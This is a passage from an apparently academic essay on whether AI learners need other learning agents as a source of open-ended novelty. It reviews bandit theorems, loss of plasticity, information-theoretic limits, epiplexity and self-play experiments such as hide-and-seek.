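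The frozen source must also supply as many new tasks as the adapting one, or the learner may run short of tasks. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, made this comparison with a small language model that wrote short programs and predicted what each would print. Running the programs gave the correct answers. Over three rounds, successive versions of the model produced 2,100 programs whose output they had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. Training on these programs raised accuracy on a new exam from 8.3% to 16.7%. The same number of programs from the original model raised it to 14.6%, and the difference between the two results was inconclusive. The unchanging source therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain. If Schröder had instead stopped the supply of programs altogether, the source's adaptation would have seemed far more important.

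It also matters which part of a system the experimenter freezes. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, used a frozen language model to write and revise mathematics problems. Their method tended to keep a revision if it was harder for the current solver. After three rounds, a solver trained this way averaged 47.6% on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.9% for one trained with R-Zero, whose question writer also learns. The choice of problems still changed with the solver, so this result doesn't show that adaptation is unnecessary. Even a simpler version without revisions discarded problems that were too easy or too hard for the solver. To remove adaptation from the problem source completely, an experimenter would have to freeze the selection of problems as well as the model that writes them.

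When one model both writes and answers the questions, freezing the question writer also removes useful practice. Lu and colleagues found that training a model only to write questions raised its accuracy on one set of general questions from 44.2% to 52.4%. They think it got better at using the search tool. So some of what a solver loses when the question writer is frozen may be practice at searching, which is unrelated to the novelty of the questions.

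Even a well-controlled freezing test can't show that the source of novelty has to be an agent, because freezing an evolutionary search might also stop a learner's progress. To support the narrow version of the claim, an experimenter would have to replace the rival with an adaptive process that is not an agent, while keeping the learner, the number of tasks and the computing power the same.

The length of the run also limits the conclusion. A learner that keeps improving after a freeze may still be learning from variety the source already contained, and it could plateau later. A plateau would show only that this source has run out for this learner, since a richer unchanging source might have lasted longer.

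## Whether a fixed world runs out of things to teach

The argument that only other learning agents supply lasting novelty assumes that every learner eventually runs out of things to learn in a fixed world, one with unchanging rules and no other learners. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this happens in some very simple worlds, but they also construct one where it does not.

### Small worlds

Their theorems concern bandits and measure learning by the bit-equivalent, the least information that an agent needs to expect a given reward. Theorem 8 covers any bandit with a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$. For every agent $\pi$ and every number of turns $T$, the average bit-equivalent satisfies

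$$\overline{B}_T(\pi) \le \log|\mathcal{A}|$$

This is because an agent can use its knowledge only by choosing an action, and singling out one action takes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits of information. An agent facing 1,000 buttons can use about 10 bits, and one facing a million can use about 20, however long they play.

This limit holds even if the agent learns far more than it can use. Suppose each button has a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A single press reveals that button's reward to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But the agent can only use the number to decide which button to press.

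An infinite set of buttons can keep teaching an agent for longer, though not much longer if each button's average payout is independent of the others. An agent can try at most $T$ buttons in $T$ turns, and it has no reason to prefer one untried button to another. At best it can pick the best of $T$, so Theorem 9 limits the average bit-equivalent to $\log T$, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 turns and 20 after a million. Zhu and Van Roy don't count this world as open-ended because that growth is too slow. Still, $\log T$ grows without bound, so such a world may never completely run out of things to teach.

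### The insatiable bandit

The counterexample, which Zhu and Van Roy call the "insatiable linear bandit", is like an endless row of switches. Each switch $i$ has a fixed, hidden value $\theta_i$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. At each step, the only agent in this world turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus random noise.

Most switches do harm. Only about 16% have a positive value, and those are worth about 0.53 each on average. An agent that knows a switch's value will turn it on only if the value is positive, so each switch it has fully learned adds

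$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_i, 0)] = \phi(1) - \Phi(-1) \approx 0.242 - 0.159 = 0.083$$

to its expected reward per turn. Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the probability of falling below a given point on it. A hundred learned switches add about 8.3, a thousand add about 83, and there are always more to test.

The extra reward also takes extra knowledge. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information, so an agent needs at least 24 bits for an expected reward of 8.3. The values of the switches are independent, like the payouts of the infinitely many buttons. However, an agent can press only one button at a time, so finding a better button makes its earlier finds useless, whereas it can leave every good switch on and keep adding more.

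Thompson sampling, a standard way to explore, fails in this world. The agent draws a random guess for each unknown from a range of plausible values, then acts as though the guesses were true. In ordinary bandits, this makes it try uncertain options from time to time. Here, about 16% of its guesses about untested switches are positive, and there are infinitely many untested switches, so the agent would try to turn on infinitely many at once, which the rules forbid.

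Restricting the agent to the first $M$ switches does not solve the problem. Each switch it turns on by a random guess still loses 1 point on average. With 1,000 untested switches, it would turn on about 159 and lose about 159 points on average, and this loss grows without limit as $M$ increases. Keeping $M$ small and fixed avoids heavy losses, but then the agent can never use more than $M$ bits.

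In Zhu and Van Roy's variant, $M$ grows. Time is divided into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 turns and so on, and in each period the agent considers a number of switches proportional to the period's length. This gives it time to learn about its current switches before it takes on many more. Its expected reward per turn and its average bit-equivalent both grow in proportion to time, which is the fastest growth any agent can achieve in this world. The constants in the proof allow at most about one switch for every 18,000 turns of a period, though a practical agent could probably add switches faster. A designer has to give the agent its schedule in advance, which Zhu and Van Roy list as a limitation. The schedule is a simple curriculum, but its one rule applies indefinitely, so the designer never has to write another task.

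The result does not depend on unlimited rewards. Zhu and Van Roy also consider a version that converts the total $x$ into a reward of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 8.3 becomes about 0.9998. To expect a reward of $\rho$, an agent needs at least

$$2\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho} - 2$$

bits, so this minimum rises by 2 bits each time the agent halves its distance from a perfect reward. An agent that tests one new switch per turn halves that distance at a steady rate, so the information it uses keeps growing in proportion to time. The world is open-ended by their definition even though the agent soon has almost nothing left to gain. A developer would see little benefit in such a world, just as a language model gets no signal from tasks it always solves.

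Defenders of the premise can object that the insatiable bandit has an infinite stock of things to learn only because its inventors assumed one. With 1,000 switches, the agent could earn at most about 83 per turn on average, and would then have nothing left to learn. The example shows that fixed rules alone do not guarantee exhaustion, but leaves open whether any real world is rich enough to avoid it. Learning from other agents can also be finite, since a series of ever-better Go opponents must end.

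The novelty in the example is also repetitive. Every switch presents the same problem, which the agent can solve by the same method. It collects endless facts without acquiring a new skill, and what it learns about one switch doesn't help it with the next. The example lacks the "compounding innovation" that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope for, in which each new behaviour makes further ones possible. Someone who wants open-ended training to produce new abilities could reasonably regard the insatiable bandit as another form of Compton's oatmeal.

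The theory also covers only bandits, where an action never affects what the agent faces next. A world in which an agent can build tools or close off its own options might take longer to run out of things to teach, or run out sooner. Both the exhaustion theorems and the counterexample have this limit, so the theorems do not establish that ordinary fixed environments run out.

### Worlds bigger than the learner

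An agent in the insatiable bandit needs a memory that grows with the number of switches it has learned. Real agents have limited memory, and most of what surrounds them will not fit into it. The reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out this idea, the big world hypothesis, in a 2024 paper. Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote its central statement in their lecture slides, *Beyond the Markov Property*: in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, wrote in its account of an earlier talk by Javed that such an agent therefore cannot represent the best policy.

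Most research benchmarks, by contrast, are smaller than the agents trained on them. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard collection of Atari games that needs only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes of program. DQN, a well-known agent that plays these games, has more than 1.7 million adjustable parameters, which is small by today's standards. Experience with such benchmarks may therefore make fixed worlds look easier to exhaust than they usually are.

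An agent that is too small to store a whole solution may do best to keep relearning parts of it. Suppose an agent crosses an unchanging floor with large black and white patches and has to predict the colour of the next tile, but it can store only one number. If it settles on one number for good, that number has to be a compromise between black and white, but if it keeps moving the number towards the colour of recent tiles, it will be nearly right everywhere except at the borders. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver call this continual adjustment tracking. They show, on a small example and on a program that learns Go, that it can outperform any algorithm that converges.

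Abel and colleagues' definition of continual reinforcement learning states formally when the best agents never stop. They treat an agent $\lambda$ as a function that gives the probabilities of its next action after any history $h$ of actions and observations. The basis $\Lambda_B$ is the set of functions that count as basic behaviours, and $\Lambda^*$ is the set of agents that perform best among those available. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning, relative to that basis, if

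$$\forall \lambda \in \Lambda^*,\ \forall h,\ \forall b \in \Lambda_B,\ \exists h':\quad \lambda(hh') \ne b(hh')$$

where $h$ is any history that can occur and $hh'$ is a possible continuation of it. In words, whatever has happened so far, and whichever basic behaviour $b$ one picks, each of the best agents may still do something different from $b$ later on.

Abel and colleagues use Go to illustrate the usual view, in which an agent masters a task and can then stop learning. An agent large enough to store perfect play could stop. If all the available agents are far smaller, the best of them may have to keep adjusting to the positions in front of them, which would make the same game a continual learning problem. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) describes how an agent with limited capacity must discard some information to take in more, and how a complex world appears to it to be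 changing even if the rules stay the same.

The big world hypothesis therefore weakens the premise that learners exhaust fixed worlds, but it does not show that an agent in a big world will keep improving. The agent on the black and white floor adjusts its number forever and never gets better at predicting tiles. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) also interprets the hypothesis as being about tracking rather than memorising, and judges a learner by its current error instead of by how much it has forgotten. A learner can do well on that measure without accumulating anything. Those who argue that open-ended novelty comes from other learners mean more than this by the term.

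### An agent inside its own world

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of world that remains bigger than any agent in it, however big developers make the agent, because the agent is part of the world.

They require that such a world be able to run any algorithm and that every part of it follow the same local rule. Conway's Game of Life meets both requirements. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Researchers have shown that patterns in the grid can act as a general-purpose computer, so in principle a pattern could be a learning agent that receives inputs and produces outputs at its edges. However large the pattern is, it occupies a finite number of cells in an infinite grid.

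Lewandowski and colleagues propose to measure how well such an agent keeps adapting by what they call its interactivity. If $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ from $y$, an agent's interactivity is

$$\mathbb{I} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where "past" and "future" are the sequences of its inputs and outputs before and after the present moment. An agent that repeats one action forever has low interactivity, because a short program describes its future. An agent that acts at random also has low interactivity, because its past does not help to predict its future. The measure is high only for behaviour that is complex but builds on what came before. Lewandowski and colleagues compare this to the balance between novelty and learnability in the definition by Hughes and colleagues. They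 prove that an agent's size limits the interactivity it can reach.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so their experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two predictors, one that stops learning now and one that keeps learning. The agent's score is the first predictor's squared errors minus the second's. To score well, the agent must behave in ways that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict.

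The experiments have no outside world, since the agent observes only its own actions. With an ordinary deep network, which has nonlinear units, the agent could not sustain its score, and its actions showed no predictable structure. With a deep linear network, whose layers together compute only a linear function, the agent sustained its score and learned to produce actions that rose and fell in a wave whose shape kept changing. Widening the linear network helped a little, and adding layers helped a lot.

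A single learner can therefore keep generating learnable change for itself, at least for the length of these experiments. However, the waves had no other use. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other behaviour of similar complexity, but they did not test this. They also prove that an agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost automatically from the objective, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as the frozen one and so scores zero. A world that can run any program can also run other learners, so a defender of the claim could attribute lasting novelty in an infinite grid to them. That would not explain the results of these experiments, which contained only one agent.

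### Learners that lose the ability to learn

A learner may also stop improving because something has gone wrong inside it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network learned to distinguish one pair after another, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones. The network classified up to 88% of new images correctly on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

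In another of their experiments, a simulated robot resembling an ant had to learn to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The world was fixed, with the friction of the floor staying the same for 50 million steps. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant failed in every episode. Most units in the network had become inactive. The ant had lost a skill it once had and could not learn it again, so its lack of progress did not mean that there was nothing left to learn.

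Dohare and colleagues found that some changes to training prevent much of this damage. Penalizing large weights (the strengths of a network's connections) let the photograph-classifying network keep improving for at least 5,000 pairs. Their own method, continual backpropagation, did better still. At each step, it resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values like those used at the start of training.

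Training a new network in the same world is one way to tell whether the old network has lost some of its ability to learn or the world has nothing left to teach. Dohare and colleagues did this with another collection of images, to which they added five classes at a time. Once all 100 classes were in use, the network that had been training throughout was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes. If a new network of the same size does no better than the old one, a larger network might. There is reason to think the world has run out of things to teach only if neither gets any further, and even then a better learning method might find more.

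In 2026, Tang and colleagues examined how much of the difficulty comes from loss of plasticity and how much from poor memory. In their grid world, an agent collects mushrooms but can see only the area around it. Some mushrooms are poisonous, and in one version the most valuable ones grow back slowly. Agents lost plasticity here too, and existing remedies helped somewhat. A memory of what they had seen helped more, but agents with one still did worse than simple search methods. Another version produces an endless stream of new tasks without any other learner, and current agents struggle with it.

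*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for preserving old skills and for maintaining the ability to learn new ones. None of the results it examines established that an agent could do both throughout a continuing lifetime. Continual backpropagation, for instance, does nothing specific to protect skills the agent is not currently using. Some of the most direct evidence came from a test of CLEAR, which trains an agent on a mix of old and new experience. The agent learned an added task about as quickly late in training as early on, but the test covered only a small group of tasks.

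Adding other learners would not repair a damaged network. In a version of the ant experiment where the friction changed every 2 million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then performed worse and worse. An opponent that kept changing its strategy would similarly require the network to keep adapting.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics has fixed rules, no opponent, and infinitely many statements to prove. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and rules.

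Mathematics is also less repetitive than the row of switches. A program that tries every string of symbols in order of length would eventually find a proof of any provable statement. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. This means that no one can calculate in advance how long a method might need to find a proof, because an algorithm could then run the method for that long and, if it found nothing, conclude that there was no proof. Every method is therefore slow on some provable statements. Most provable statements are still useless for training. The checker will accept any number of sums like 2 + 3 = 5, but a learner needs problems that it can solve sometimes but not always. Experiments on theorem-proving self-play test whether a model can find such problems itself.

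AI systems have found new results in mathematics where a program can check the answer. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose and revise programs, and an automatic evaluator scores them. The company announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49. A program can confirm the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the correct product, so the rules are as fixed as those of Lean.

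This result shows that a world with fixed rules still had something new to discover after decades of human work. But AlphaEvolve searched with language models that had already finished training, so its success does not show that training on mathematical problems would keep improving a model for another year, let alone indefinitely. Language models also start from a large body of human writing, including mathematics, so their discoveries are weak evidence of how far a solitary learner could get from the axioms alone.

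A direct test would keep the checker fixed, continue training on new problems of suitable difficulty, and measure success on problems the model had not seen. If progress stopped, researchers would need to try a new network and a larger one before concluding that mathematics had nothing left for a model to learn.

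## Whether a closed simulation can produce new information

A proof checker, a Go program and a learning opponent can all run on one computer with no outside connection. Everything that computer produces follows from its initial program and some random numbers, so it may seem that it can't produce anything new. If this objection is right, it applies to self-play as much as to generated environments.

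### The data processing inequality

The objection comes from a theorem of information theory. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, which stand in two rows of two. Identifying the right door takes 2 bits of information, and a note that gives the row supplies 1 bit. Someone who has only the note can copy it, translate it or write a book about it, but nobody can learn more than 1 bit about the prize from the result. If a copyist names the wrong row 10% of the time, readers get only about 0.53 bits.

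In general, let $X$ be the fact of interest, $Y$ some data about it, and $Z$ anything that someone makes from $Y$ without further access to $X$. The data processing inequality states that

$$\mathbb{I}(X;Z) \le \mathbb{I}(X;Y)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Random choices along the way don't help if they are independent of $X$. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, adds that processing can still be worthwhile, for instance because it can make a computation tractable.

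Wang and colleagues, who ran the question-writing method R-Zero until its accuracy declined, apply the inequality to models that train on their own output. Here $X$ is the capability that the model is trying to acquire and $P_t$ is the model's parameters in round $t$. The model generates data $Q_t$ from its parameters, and training then turns $P_t$ and $Q_t$ into $P_{t+1}$. They assume that neither step uses any signal about $X$ beyond $P_t$, and that the random numbers involved are independent of $X$. It follows that

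$$\max\{\mathbb{I}(Q_t;X),\ \mathbb{I}(P_{t+1};X)\} \le \mathbb{I}(P_t;X)$$

Neither the new data nor the new model contains more information about the capability than the old model did. Wang and colleagues call this Generative Containment. It holds for every method of generating data and training on them that meets the assumptions, but it doesn't predict how quickly a model will use up the information it has.

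The assumptions don't hold when there is external data or a check against the truth. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) derives the same limit and adds feedback from an environment as another exception. It also describes a model that judged conversations and had to infer its own grading criteria. The model got worse at judging because its criteria drifted, even though the conversations stayed the same.

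### What the inequality leaves open

The limit matters most for facts that don't follow from anything in the system. A sealed computer with no data on a town can't work out how many people live there, however many agents it runs.

Go is different because its rules determine the best strategy. A simulator that contains the rules also determines perfect play, so the inequality allows a player inside it to learn that strategy in full. The player's parameters reflect little of it at first. They can improve because the rules determine who won each game, and the result is a signal about good play that doesn't come from the parameters. A program that learns Go this way therefore falls outside the assumptions of Generative Containment, even though nothing enters the simulator from outside.

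A proof checker can play the same role. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) imagines a sealed system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem. An agent writes proofs, a checker such as Lean verifies them, and the agent earns a reward for each theorem it newly proves from a fixed collection. It also builds up a store of reusable lemmas. Schaul argues that a closed system can keep improving if its feedback stays in line with the real goal, its experience stays broad enough, and it has enough computing power and memory.

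Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, also treat the inequality as a limit that computation can't raise, though computation can make more of the information within that limit accessible to a learner with limited resources. They add that a system needs some independent criterion, such as a proof checker or an experiment, to tell whether a change is an improvement.

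### Structure for a learner with limited computing

Information theory needs a way to describe what a Go player gains in training, even though the rules already determine perfect play. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical measures miss this gain because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

Their simplest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose it turns 256 bits into a million. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so by Shannon's measure the string contains at most 256 bits. If the generator is secure, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the string from coin tosses, so to such an observer it contains about a million bits. A deterministic program has therefore created unpredictability, but nothing a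 learner can use.

Finzi and colleagues separate useful structure from unpredictability. For a random dataset $D$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program that describes the data most briefly:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(D)}\right] \right\}$$

$\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can, within the time limit, both assign probabilities to possible datasets and sample from them. $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. The epiplexity of the data, $S_T(D) = |P^*|$, is the length of the best program, $P^*$. The time-bounded entropy of the data, $H_T(D) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(D)]$, is the average number of further bits needed with that program.

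A million fair coin tosses have a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign heads and tails equal probability. The string 010101… has little of either. English text has far more epiplexity, because a program that predicts it well must capture many regularities.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and examine their loss curves. The loss is the number of bits by which each token, a small piece of the data, surprises the network. If $P_i$ is the network before it trains on item $Z_i$, and $P_M$ is the final network, they estimate epiplexity as

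$$\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

This is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, it averages 1 bit above its final level, so the estimate is a million bits. The final loss gives the time-bounded entropy per token. On random data the loss never falls, and on a simple pattern it drops almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

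The estimate is rough. A stricter method, which trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between their predictions, typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The rough estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest simulations. Each is a row of black and white cells. At every step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, trained language models to predict the last row from the first, and estimated both measures for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

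| Rule | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | Falls slowly and keeps falling | High | Medium |

The first row determines the last, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds no information under any of the rules. The three programs are also almost identical and take the same computing power to run. Yet only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. It produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that recognises them can predict roughly where they will end up without working through every step.

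A second experiment with rule 54 shows how this structure depends on the learner's limits. Some models predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out every fourth row on the way. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain point, the step-by-step models did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about market simulators, from which a learner can learn much less once it has their source code. So a learner can still run out of things to learn from a simple world if it becomes powerful enough to simulate it. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where an exact simulation would take far too much computing power.

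A model can also learn a skill that the program generating its training data doesn't use. In another experiment, a program produced sequences of eight symbols, with set probabilities for which symbol followed which. The program could look up all of these probabilities, but the model was given only some and had to estimate the rest from the sequence. Models that had to both look up and estimate probabilities acquired more structure than models that had to do only one.

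### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is a short program, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in those parameters came from. By classical measures, the network contains hardly any information, since a short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce it.

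They answer that the computation created it. With unlimited computing power, a short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, so the best strategy contains little information for an observer with such power. A real player can't do this and needs to know about openings, tactics and what the pieces are worth in different positions. AlphaZero's network had to store knowledge of this kind.

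The explanation relies on an analogy with the automata, because Finzi and colleagues do not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games. The number of parameters also overstates how much the network has learned, since what it has learned can usually be described much more briefly than by listing the weights.

### Agents inside the simulation

Agents that train together in a sealed simulator form a single computation with it. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the group behind Generative Containment, treats an isolated society of $M$ agents this way. It combines all their parameters into one joint state and proves that, for any $M$, this state can't gain information about an external standard, in this case human judgements of safety.

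One agent can still learn from another. If one knows the prize's row and the other knows its column, each can go from 1 bit of information to 2 by talking. But the pair had 2 bits between them from the start, and a written note giving the column would have helped the first agent just as much.

The argument that a sealed environment can't produce anything new therefore applies equally to the agents inside it, including AlphaZero. If AlphaZero's training did create learnable structure, then computation can create such structure, and rule 54 does so without any agents. So the data processing inequality doesn't support the premise that only other learners can keep supplying novelty.

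A defender of the claim can reply that rule 54 produces only a limited amount of structure, whereas open-ended learning needs a supply that keeps growing. The automaton experiments can't refute this, because they were finite and the models' computing power was limited. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that there are datasets whose epiplexity grows without bound as they get longer. However, the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, and the proof doesn't identify any such dataset.

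They also extrapolate from measured loss curves. If the power law fitted to language data continued to hold, ten times as much text would contain about five times as much structure that a learner with unlimited computing power could learn. An ever-larger learner could then keep learning from an unchanging source, with diminishing returns. But people wrote the text, so this is not evidence about worlds without other learners.

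### Whether agents produce structure more efficiently

The weak form of the claim, that other learners are the best source of novelty, could still be true if they produce useful structure more efficiently. An opponent that improves alongside the learner can keep posing problems of suitable difficulty, whereas rule 54 produces the same kind of pattern whatever the learner knows. Schaul expects multi-agent games to broaden a system's experience, and suggests, as an intuition, that a circle of philosophers would get further than one person talking to themselves for millennia.

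In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of coding tasks written by language models. Stronger models wrote tasks with more learnable structure. Tasks that asked for a program matching given inputs and outputs had much more of it than tasks that asked for a program's input or output. But when a model trained by self-play over several rounds, the epiplexity of its tasks fluctuated sharply instead of rising. The model also became worse at solving tasks, and the tasks it wrote became less varied. The experiments were small, and Liu, Qi and colleagues caution that epiplexity is not yet a widely validated measure.

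Comparisons between kinds of data are hard to interpret too. Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in records of chess games, and least in small images, where over 99% of the information was random to the models. This ranking doesn't establish that intelligent agents produce unusually rich data, because people played the chess games as well as writing the text, and encoding the images differently raised their epiplexity considerably.

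Data can also adapt to a learner without an opponent. In an experiment that Finzi and colleagues reanalysed, a method called Adaptive Data Optimization gave a 1.3-billion-parameter language model more of whichever kinds of text it was learning fastest. After training on 125 billion tokens, the model did better on outside tests than one trained on the standard mix, and its data had higher estimated epiplexity.

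A fair comparison would also have to count the computation used to produce the data. Each of the automaton examples took about 67,000 cell updates, including 1,000 steps to prepare the starting row. A language model with 7 billion parameters, like one of the task writers that Liu and colleagues tested, needs about 14 billion operations to write a single token. The automaton uses far less computation, but what a learner picks up from it may be useless for writing code, and epiplexity doesn't measure whether structure is useful. To show that agents are more efficient, researchers would have to give both sources the same total amount of computation and compare how well the learners do on outside tasks. Liu and colleagues compared language models only with one another, so their results don't show whether agents are more efficient than automata.

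## What competing agents teach each other in games

The case for other learners as a source of open-ended novelty depends on the assumption that interacting learners keep giving one another new tasks. Games are good for testing this because researchers can save every version of a player and later have any two play each other to see which is better.

### One round of self-play

Suppose a program is learning a two-player board game from scratch. A round of self-play has four steps:

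1. The program plays many games against a copy of itself. At first both sides move almost at random.
2. The rules determine who won each game.
3. Training makes the winning side's moves more frequent and the losing side's moves less frequent.
4. The improved program replaces the copy, and the next round begins.

Both sides start each round equally strong, so the program wins about half its games, which is also the win rate at which results are most informative. If the chance of winning is $p$ and there are no draws, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a beginner training against a grandmaster would never win a game and so would never receive a reward to learn from.

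The copy also shares the program's weaknesses. Leibo and colleagues explain that once the program learns to exploit one of its own errors, it starts losing games when it makes that error, which creates an incentive to stop. As a result, the moves it plays most often can change repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, rediscovered several standard corner sequences that Go players use in the opening, then dropped some of them for new variations.

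Because the win rate stays near one half, researchers have to test a program against older versions or outside opponents to find out whether it is improving.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows how much agents can learn from competing in a simple game. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them so that the other team could not move them. Hiders earned 1 point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise, and seekers earned the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other scoring rule was a penalty for straying too far from the play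 area, so agents were not directly rewarded for touching a box.

The two teams went through six strategies:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and walls and locked the boxes in place.
3. After about 100 million games, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Soon afterwards, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
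5. After about 380 million games, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because an agent could push itself along while holding the box beneath it.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Their standard model, which had 1.6 million parameters, reached it after 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training. Models that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it. Hiders and seekers shared one network, but separate networks also went through all six stages, though they needed more games.

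For comparison, the researchers trained agents in the same world without the game and rewarded them for reaching states they had rarely visited. When states were defined only by the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved boxes a great deal. When states also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less. A second curiosity method, designed for complex observations, did only slightly better. The designer therefore had to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, whereas in hide-and-seek the competition made boxes and ramps worth exploring. This supports the objection Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues raise against curiosity.

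The skills transferred less well than the videos might suggest. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than both untrained and curiosity-trained agents on three of five tests in the same simulator. They were slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents at counting hidden objects. They also learned the shelter-building test slightly more slowly than untrained agents, even though they had practised building shelters for millions of games.

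Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this world allows only a limited number of strategies and that agents will probably not get past the sixth strategy. The opponents could still adapt, but they had little left to do with boxes and ramps. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers made the layouts less random, so the variety came from both the world and the rivalry.

### Why competition can go in circles

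Competition can also stall while both players keep changing. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that chases its own tail. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each new player trains only against the latest one, and the first player always chooses rock. The second learns to choose paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each round looks like a success because every player beats its predecessor in every game.

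In larger games, forgetting can have the same effect. A network that trains only against its latest opponent may lose the ability to beat older ones, so a strategy that disappeared long ago can return and succeed.

One remedy, called fictitious play, is to train each new player against all the earlier ones in equal proportion. The table shows this method for rock-paper-scissors, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

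| Round | Earlier players | Best reply | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | 0.50 |
| 3 | rock, paper, paper | scissors (or paper) | 0.33 |
| 4 | rock, paper, paper, scissors | scissors | 0.25 |

Over many rounds, the collection approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better if only they change strategy. Any reply to it wins, draws and loses equally often. Fictitious play gets the players out of the cycle, but they then have nothing left to learn from the game.

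### Leagues and response oracles

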